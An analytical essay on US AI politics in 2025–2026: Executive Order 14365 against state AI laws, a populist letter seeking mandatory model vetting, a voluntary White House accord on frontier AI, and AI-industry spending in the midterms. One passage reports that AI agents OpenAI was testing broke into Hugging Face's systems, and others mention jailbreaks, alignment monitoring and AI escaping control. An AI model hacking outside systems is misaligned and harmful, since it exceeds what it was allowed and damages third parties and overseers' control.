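The new wording is the clearest case of populist influence on Trump's AI policy, because it addressed objections that conservatives had just made. But it addressed Blackburn's and the governors' objections more than Bannon's. The critics won a promise on children and performers' rights, but nobody won a commitment to test powerful models. The order also kept its main purpose. A photograph published with Levy's June 2026 report shows Cruz and Sacks standing beside Trump as he displays the signed order.

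The White House also used the censorship argument to promote the order to conservatives. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that states such as California and Colorado were considering rules to make companies "censor outputs and insert left-wing ideology". It quoted Trump's complaint about "Woke AI" and mentioned Google's AI-generated Black George Washington.

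### What Executive Order 14365 does

The order gives federal officials several ways to press the states:

- The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list must identify laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
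- States on the list lose their "non-deployment" BEAD money, which is what remains after a state has paid to build its broadband networks.
- Other agencies consider whether to give discretionary grants only to states that have no such law or that agree not to enforce one while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law.

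The part about disclosure matters most for catastrophic risk. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer can argue that such a law violates its freedom of speech, and American courts do protect businesses from some kinds of forced statement. So even if decoupling removes every rule about what a model may output, the developer can still object on free-speech grounds. The objection is weaker when the law requires a confidential report to a regulator instead of a public document, and courts often uphold requirements to disclose plain facts.

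The order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but the exemptions only bar Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt those laws in the legislation they draft for Congress. They don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House told the Associated Press that it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but officials can change their minds. The order doesn't exempt laws on catastrophic risk, and two months after Trump signed it, the White House opposed Utah's bill.

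A president can't void a state law by executive order, because an order only tells officials how to use powers they already have. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule, and few federal rules on AI exist.

The broadband condition has a similar weakness, because Congress decides what conditions to attach to the money it spends. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state that lost money could point out to a court that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to delete a provision linking BEAD money to state AI laws, though judges are wary of reading much into proposals that Congress rejected.

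### What the order had achieved by the end of 2026

The Justice Department announced its task force on January 9, 2026. The department's suit over Colorado's act had produced no ruling when the state replaced the act in May. In mid-June Levy found no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to enforce the order by suing a state or withholding money. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless he did not count it because the act had been replaced. At the end of November Broadband Breakfast still listed a first court ruling on the administration's theories among the things to watch for.

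The threat had little visible effect on legislatures. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The sponsor of the Illinois bill on frontier developers described the state to Levy as "pretty independent."

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative framework the order had called for. The administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws that conflict with its views, and for laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Broadband Breakfast reported that Matt Schruers of CCIA welcomed its urgency but warned that rules not matched to risk could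 face legal challenges. The subjects added to preemption were again those conservatives had complained about in December. No large AI accident had occurred, so the White House probably added them because of populist pressure and the approaching campaign.

On July 1, more than three months after the order's deadline, the Federal Trade Commission's two members voted to seek comment on a policy statement. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The order had argued that if a state makes a developer change a model's truthful answers, for example to even out results between racial groups, the developer is deceiving its customers, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban and has to give way.

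Each step is open to challenge. A program's ranking of job applicants is a judgment, so it's often unclear what a truthful version would be. A policy statement only gives the commission's reading of a law, which courts will interpret for themselves. The theory also fits catastrophic-risk laws badly, because a requirement to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor doesn't change a model's answers. The commission would need another argument against California's frontier law.

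### The letter of May 18, 2026

Before the populists wrote to Trump, Anthropic's Mythos had already led the White House to start reconsidering its light approach to frontier models. The model's hacking skill had alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve in April, and Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, organizations and governments so that they could test and strengthen their defenses. According to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, the reaction to Mythos led the administration to consider ending a bitter quarrel with the company. Earlier that year the administration had named Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose", which could have included domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration also signed agreements to review more developers' models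 before release.

When more than 60 Trump allies wrote to the president on May 18, the debate was already under way. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reports that the White House was weighing several options, but that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval of models. The signers, by contrast, asked for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems", and compared such systems to nuclear technology and aircraft, which the government already inspects and licenses.

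The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names four signers besides Kremer, Bannon and Steinhauser: Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC (a conservative campaign group) and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Many of the others were pastors and regional activists. The signers argued that private companies can't be trusted to police themselves, and that some had openly discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values.

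The letter made few demands about speech, but it did touch on the subject. According to The Decoder, the signers listed election integrity among the things AI could threaten and "targeted disinformation" among its present uses. Conservatives suspect officials of policing opinion on both subjects. The signers wanted to require approval only for dangerous models, but an official who wanted authority over political content could have quoted these other passages in support, which is the danger Sacks warns about. Bannon's allies apparently didn't see their list as a problem, perhaps because they were thinking of foreign enemies and fraudsters.

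### What Trump signed instead

But three days later, on May 21, Trump canceled the signing of an order on powerful models at the last minute, although aides had already weakened it to voluntary controls. Observers blamed his allies in Silicon Valley, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Kremer told AFP that technology companies and their lobbyists "have built a moat around the White House". She has reason to blame them instead of Trump, whose leadership she called "absolutely amazing", but her complaint suggests she doesn't think her side is winning.

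Trump did sign an order on June 2. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as one of a series of measures on innovation and cybersecurity. The order relied on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House kept confidential. On September 9 a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a secret process that gave the federal government priority access to frontier systems.

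Kremer claimed the June order as a win. According to Raw Story, she said it showed that "you can promote American innovation without sacrificing American values", and her coalition had argued with Sacks over how far the government should regulate models' hacking skills. The populists may have helped revive a canceled order within two weeks, since Trump had some reason to avoid a second public quarrel with Bannon after the moratorium. But officials had planned the order before the letter arrived. It gave the government early access to models with dangerous skills, which suited the security agencies. It left out the signers' main demand, that a company should need permission to release such a model.

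Trump's officials were willing to use state power against an AI developer. In June the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, and the Pentagon had punished the company for refusing its terms. The officials used that power for military access and security, and the populists had not yet persuaded them to make a safety test compulsory.

### The Bannon–Sanders summit

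In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, credits the hack with setting off that autumn's safety push. By September, AI developers themselves were calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal.

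On September 15 Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the Future of Life Institute organized in Washington. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) notes that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be.

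They disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, with "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". A treaty requires some trust and continuing contact between the two governments, and Bannon's plan would cut off most of that contact. Sanders would also have been an awkward partner for a Trump ally trying to persuade the president, since he used the event to call Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing".

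Bannon's demand about chips is a separate test of his influence, because it has little to do with safety rules or censorship. The White House had moved against him on it in December 2025, when, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. But by then Nvidia was in a scandal over alleged smuggling and Chinese espionage, which explains the timing better than Bannon's speech does.

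### The White House accord of September 29

Two weeks after the summit, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies said they should have internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review it all. No law or agency enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

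The May letter had warned against this arrangement. The accord requires more of a company than the June order did, at least on paper, but it replaces the government examiner with one the company pays.

| | Letter of May 18 | Order of June 2 | Accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | The government | The government, through early access | Company staff and outside auditors |
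| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides on release | The government | The company | The company |

The accord's contents fit the incidents best. Duball reports that the companies are to give their oversight staff enough power to make sure models do not hack into outside systems, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. Mark Zuckerberg said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves. None of the four steps covers job losses, children or data centers, the subjects that bring people to Humans First's protests. The populists had helped make AI a risky subject for Republicans, but Trump settled the terms with the people they were protesting against.

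The election probably affected the timing and the ceremony. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, with the Speaker, whose majority was at stake, beside him. Voters could see the president doing something about AI, and the companies gave up very little. However, an accord about hacking would have suited a nervous president in any year. In October, more voters rated hacking a high risk than any other danger, so the accord's main subject doesn't clearly show whether the election or the president's nervousness led to it.

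Neither Trump nor Johnson treated the accord as a first step toward the law that Bannon wanted. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. But Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Sacks said that the accord did not require any. Johnson told Fox Business that the predictions of doom were "a Chinese psy-op", according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. He thus presented the wish to restrain AI companies as serving China, whereas Bannon regards China as a reason to restrain them.

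Some of the populists' own media liked the result. A columnist at Beck's Blaze Media argued in *It’s a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly uneventful* that "laws will not save us". He quoted St. Paul on the limits of written codes, and thought that people who hoped new laws would stop a dangerous AI misunderstood where danger comes from. His argument suits the companies, and it could persuade Christian readers who share Joe Allen's dread of a machine god.

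The accord is also a small piece of evidence for decoupling. Its four steps deal with controls and audits, not a model's opinions. The administration had denounced "AI safety" as a cover for censorship, yet the president signed a commitment to monitor alignment, a term from the safety field, on the condition that nobody would compel the companies to do it.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allowed. The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm who runs the federal personnel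 office.

The group has 120 days, or until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, and how the government could respond better, including under powers it already has. That part of the group's work almost certainly comes from the incidents, because before the summer few people in government would have thought to ask how agencies learn that an AI system has broken into something.

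Clayton has said he opposes a pause. He told CNBC that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Justice Department, could already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Like the signers of the May letter, he compared AI to aviation, saying the country had promoted both flying and safety. But the government certifies an aircraft design before an airline may carry passengers in it. Applied fully to AI, the comparison would put Clayton close to Bannon's position, though nothing else he has said suggests he holds it.

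The president also told the force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. This may be a gesture to the many pastors who signed the May letter. They can be consulted but have no vote, and the people writing the report come from intelligence, the military, consumer protection and venture capital.

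The Justice Department also shifted its emphasis from the states to security. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes a task force that the department announced on November 5. It takes over the work of the January task force, whose only purpose was to fight state AI laws. The new task force's first concern is the misuse of AI by foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters. It will still coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI and advise on legislation "without burdensome regulation", so it could sue a state at any time, though that is no longer its only purpose.

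### After the midterms

The White House kept pursuing the accord after Republicans lost both chambers on November 3, which suggests it was more than a campaign gesture. On December 3 officials met with the signers and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By the end of January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review its compliance.

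The election may still have mattered, because Democrats take over Congress in January and companies that can point to auditors already at work will have a better argument against a law that requires them. The White House also wants to avoid such a law, since Trump would rather not veto a popular safety bill. The December dates therefore probably reflect both real worry about runaway agents and a wish to forestall Congress. The populists might prefer a law from a Democratic Congress to a promise from Zuckerberg, but supporting such a law would mean opposing the president more openly than Kremer has been willing to do.

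Trump's own position had hardly changed. At a summit of Pacific nations in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that "Super Intelligence" needed watching and care, but that the United States opposed any strict regulation and would not allow measures to control or repress it, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026). By then he had lost an election in which AI was a prominent issue, and his own supporters had been petitioning him for a year.

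Three days later, a bipartisan council of governors asked for more than the president would accept. Two of its four members were Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that the governors want Washington to lead on national security but warn it against overriding state laws. According to a post quoted in the article, the council also called for independent audits of frontier models and reports of serious incidents. The accord includes audits too, but does not make them mandatory. Braun and Cox will still be dealing with the White House over broadband money and disaster aid, so they risk more by signing than a broadcaster does.

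## AI regulation in the 2026 Republican primaries and midterm elections

The 2026 elections offer some evidence on whether Republicans lose votes by supporting AI audits against the president's wishes, because AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the question. Several Republicans who favored AI safeguards won their primaries, so a candidate could clearly hold that position and still win. There is much less evidence that it gained any candidate votes.

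### The two networks

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. It started in August 2025 to help candidates of either party who favor light AI regulation and a single national rule. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave at least another $25 million. It funds American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats.

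By the spring of 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The main committee's own filings list about $76 million raised by October 14 and $52 million paid out, including $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The higher figure also covers affiliated groups, including a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

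Public First Action is on the other side. Two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, run the nonprofit, which wants frontier developers to disclose more and opposes overriding state AI laws. It supports three super PACs: Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; and Public First, which backs both.

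Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had ruled out using the first gift for campaign ads, which many people had expected it to fund. Anthropic (2026) put the same limit on the second gift. However, a nonprofit that has $40 million for public education can spend more of its other income on elections.

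The donors behind most of that other income are not public. Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million even before Anthropic's second gift (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors had already gone to the super PACs. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue, and noted that Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all its donors. Some of the safety side's donors are public, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

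Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a total of over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors. That total presumably includes Anthropic's $40 million, so it overstates the amount available for ads.

### Where the money went

Most of the ad money went to primaries, and the largest share went to a Democratic one. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single House race in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a candidate in that race, had written New York's law on frontier developers, and Leading the Future had named him as its first target. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million to $15 million for him, depending on the count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher,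 another state legislator, by 39% to 35%.

The safety side therefore outspent the industry side in its most important race and lost. But Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, so the race is poor evidence about AI and no evidence about Republicans.

Groups that want stronger AI safeguards also spent more across all primaries. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's totals up to October 20, which put these groups' primary spending at $32.1 million and that of Leading the Future's network at about $26 million. In the general election, the safeguards groups spent $6.9 million and Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million.

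Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive general election races, and quoted a campaign finance researcher who thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

### Ads that leave AI out

Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had helped elect friendly candidates in 2024 with ads about subjects other than cryptocurrency. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group would talk about the economy and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI.

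The ads also contradicted one another. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a report for the investigative group Bellingcat. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network paid for the Utah ad and also supported Gober.

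The safety side's ads could be just as generic. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies, and notes that AI money from one network or the other paid for similar ads across the country.

The election results are a poor test of public opinion on AI, because ads like those for Gober did not inform voters of his views on it. The spending could still influence politicians, who know its purpose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety. If so, lawmakers would hold back some bills, an effect that election results cannot measure.

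### Republican primaries

In Utah's June 23 primary, Doug Fiefia, a Republican supporter of AI regulation, defeated sitting state senator Dan McCay by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. Four months earlier, the White House had called Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable".

The White House's hostility to the bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against its author, Fiefia. It is less clear whether the bill helped him. The year before, he had also sponsored a popular kind of law that lets people move their data from one social media service to another, and a 39-point margin usually means that voters had several reasons to replace the incumbent. A survey of primary voters could have distinguished these reasons, but state senate races rarely get one.

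The industry's side did well in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI groups' spending on the state's congressional races through mid-March, all of it for Republicans. According to HR NEWS (2026), a Substack newsletter, Gober won his primary in the 10th district. He was also an ally of Trump and a lawyer for Elon Musk, which would have mattered more to most Republican voters than his position on preemption.

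Leading the Future often chose candidates who were likely to win anyway, so it could have a good record even if its money made no difference. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that in May the group was backing Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma for the Senate, all with Trump's endorsement.

It also supported Jay Obernolte, who was about to release the draft of the Great American AI Act, which included audits and daily fines. The donor evidently cared more about a candidate's willingness to override state laws than about opposition to every safety requirement. It might not have supported a Republican who wanted audits but defended state laws.

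Money probably mattered in Montana's 1st district. Al Olszewski lost the Republican primary by 30 points after American Mission's donors paid for $877,000 in ads for his opponent, Aaron Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times. A grassroots candidate has no way to match spending on that scale. But Olszewski's complaint was about money, and nothing in the account suggests that he lost because he wanted to regulate AI.

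The safety side's strongest example is Florida's 25th district, where Defending Our Values spent almost $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and another $740,000 against one of his rivals, and Singer became the nominee. Think Big had spent $310,000 to help the Democrat he faced, Jared Moskowitz. The group that wanted stricter AI rules had therefore backed the Republican and the industry's group had backed the Democrat, which counts against the idea that AI regulation is a Democratic cause. Still, $1.6 million is a lot for a House primary, and it would help a candidate whatever the donors believed.

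In Tennessee, Public First Action opened its 2026 campaign with television ads for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, according to CIO Insider. She won both the primary and the general election. Tennesseans had re-elected her to the Senate in 2024 by almost 30 points, so her victory can be explained without AI. Her record shows that a Republican can help to defeat a measure the White House wanted, write a bill that places duties on AI developers, and remain popular in a conservative state. Because her best-known AI causes are protecting children and musicians, her record is weaker evidence of how a Republican who campaigns on the risk of losing control of AI would fare.

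### The $15 million campaign for four Republicans

In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that the project began with more than $7 million in ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds.

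The group's spending on Hawley, Cotton, Moody and Donalds was a poor test of AI as an election issue, whatever the results. Hawley was not on the ballot because he had won a new six-year term in 2024. Cotton was defending his seat in Arkansas, which Trump had carried by about 30 points. Trump supported Moody and also Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. A group that wanted to learn whether AI regulation wins votes would have spent the money on a little-known candidate in a close race.

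The group more likely wanted to reward these politicians and show others that they would have help too. Carson had said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Spending money this way makes sense if Republicans mainly fear an attack by Leading the Future, but it does not address their fear of Trump.

"Guardrails" also refers to different policies. Hawley wants the Energy Department to test frontier models, while Cotton's best-known AI proposal would make it harder to smuggle advanced chips to China. Many Republicans who favor Cotton's proposal would oppose Hawley's.

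### The November results

Democrats won the Senate and the House, where they took at least 259 seats to 173. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues.

Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in riskier races lost. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost with 46.5% of the vote despite more than $2 million in support from the group. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Flint in Montana also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which collects these results from WIRED and TechCrunch, adds that dozens of Leading the Future's other candidates won, mostly in safe seats. It also cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

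The losers were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so their defeats do not show that voters punished them for taking AI money. Guardrails Alliance, a rival group, spent over $1 million against Flint in Montana and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost.

| Republican | Connection with AI | Result | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doug Fiefia, Utah Senate | Wrote the frontier bill the White House opposed | Won primary, 69.5% to 30.5% | Other issues; a vulnerable incumbent |
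| Chris Gober, Texas 10th | Support from American Mission | Won primary | Ally of Trump |
| Scott Singer, Florida 25th | About $1.6 million from Defending Our Values, for him or against a rival | Won nomination | The size of the spending |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee governor | Ads from Public First Action | Won primary and general election | Already popular statewide |
| Aaron Flint, Montana 1st | Support from American Mission; attacks from Guardrails Alliance | Won primary by 30 points, lost in November | Spending in the primary; Democratic wave |
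| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Over $2 million from American Mission | Lost in November | Democratic wave |

Some of the money for regulation was spent against Republicans. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown. Republican senators may conclude from this that supporters of AI regulation are simply part of the Democratic coalition, as the Bull Moose Project had been saying since April. Public First Action's Republican spending is partly an attempt to prevent that conclusion.

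### What the exit polls measured

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers "crucial" to their choice for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Of this 56%, 65% voted Democratic and 33% Republican.

One investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes him alongside others who warned that many issues were involved. The poll can't show that he was right, because people who had already decided to vote against Trump's party over prices or the war in Iran could sincerely say that data centers were a major factor too, especially after hearing Democratic candidates attack data centers for months. To show that AI affected the vote, a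 pollster would have to find people who changed their minds because of it, for example by interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign.

The question also did not require anyone to choose between AI and other concerns. CNN did ask for a single top concern, and Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 39% named the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, followed by health care, foreign policy and crime. These six answers add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list, and the poll cannot show where it would have ranked. Nazzaro and Frazin put the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of AI.

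The voters were unhappy with the party in power, but they did not seem to be endorsing a Democratic program on AI or anything else. NBC found that only 43% of them viewed Democrats favorably, compared with 38% for Republicans.

About a third of the 56% of voters who said AI and data centers mattered greatly to them voted Republican, which is about 18% of all voters. Some of them may not have wanted restrictions, since a voter hoping for construction jobs could also call the issue crucial. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so their opposition was not strong enough to change their votes.

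The best evidence that opposition to data centers affected the midterms comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed data centers in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The researchers found that the link persisted after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics, which makes it less likely that it only reflects Democrats' dislike of data centers. But voters could have adopted the views of candidates they had already chosen. The researchers wrote only that Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to the party's defeat.

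### Data centers and catastrophic risk

Voters expressed their views more clearly in local ballot measures, where they could restrict data centers without changing parties. They approved 40 of 41 such measures, more than half of them in Ohio. Many of the yes votes presumably came from Republicans, since 52% of Republicans in the August survey opposed a data center nearby.

But people's reasons had little to do with catastrophe. Asked to explain themselves, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life, such as noise, and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely. The concerns of this 13% are the closest to those of the safety movement, but the group includes people who simply dislike the industry.

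A company could answer most of the other complaints about a data center by paying for its own power, recycling its water and building farther from houses, but its model would be no less able to help with a bioweapon. A town that bans a data center may only send it to another state, as several analysts told Reuters. If enough places refused, AI development would slow, because training the most powerful models takes enormous amounts of electricity and computing. That would please people who want a pause, but it would slow useful AI along with dangerous AI, without anyone having inspected either.

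Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI" and of "Big Tech oligarchs". He may be right that people who come to a meeting about water will stay to hear about jobs. It would be harder to interest them in his own group's main subject, superhuman AI that escapes control.

A CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. UA.News's report on the survey gives no figures by party, and the question did not specify what the rules would be.

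### Republicans after the defeat

On November 5, Trump's first White House press secretary, Sean Spicer (2026), argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. His proposal would give Republicans a safety policy that Trump has already praised, but it would contradict him by making the accord compulsory.

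In Texas, two Republicans who changed their positions on data centers lost. Governor Greg Abbott had promised that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers, but the watchdog group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. Attorney General Ken Paxton also changed his position and lost the Senate race. Republicans could conclude that they should have changed course sooner or that changing course does not help. Trump did not change his position, and days after the election he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

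Bannon, who had spent the year warning about AI, gave other reasons for the defeat. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction* quotes him at length on the economy, the war, deportations and visas for skilled foreign workers. According to RadarOnline's *'Strap In'* (2026), he told The New York Times that the party was having "a civil war" and argued that voters had punished it for failing to carry out the populist program. Vice President Vance blamed the Iran war. If the men competing to define the party after Trump believe the war lost the election, they have no electoral reason to change its AI policy.

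The populist side also lost some of its best-known voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had fought the moratorium, said she was done supporting the party, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson announced in June that he would no longer support Republican candidates. Both cited foreign policy rather than AI. Greene can still criticize AI companies, but a Republican senator has less reason to worry about someone who has left. The tech right had a similar problem with Musk, who said on November 18, "I'm not MAGA."

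After the election, Republicans moved most readily on AI policy concerning China. Following the Nvidia scandal, Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill. Bannon had been asking for such limits, which place no requirements on American companies' models.

Democratic gains in the states may reduce Republican support for AI safety laws. Many of the next laws on frontier AI will probably come from states that Democrats have just won, so Cruz and Sacks will be able to describe them as more rules from the left.

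A few House Republicans are working with the new majority through the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Nathaniel Moran of Texas leads with the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. According to Lau and colleagues, its members want to help write AI bills and to draw on their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies when a system malfunctions. That could give a cautious Republican a reason to learn about the technology before voting on it. But the caucus has no power to hold up or pass a bill, and a safety law would need Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.
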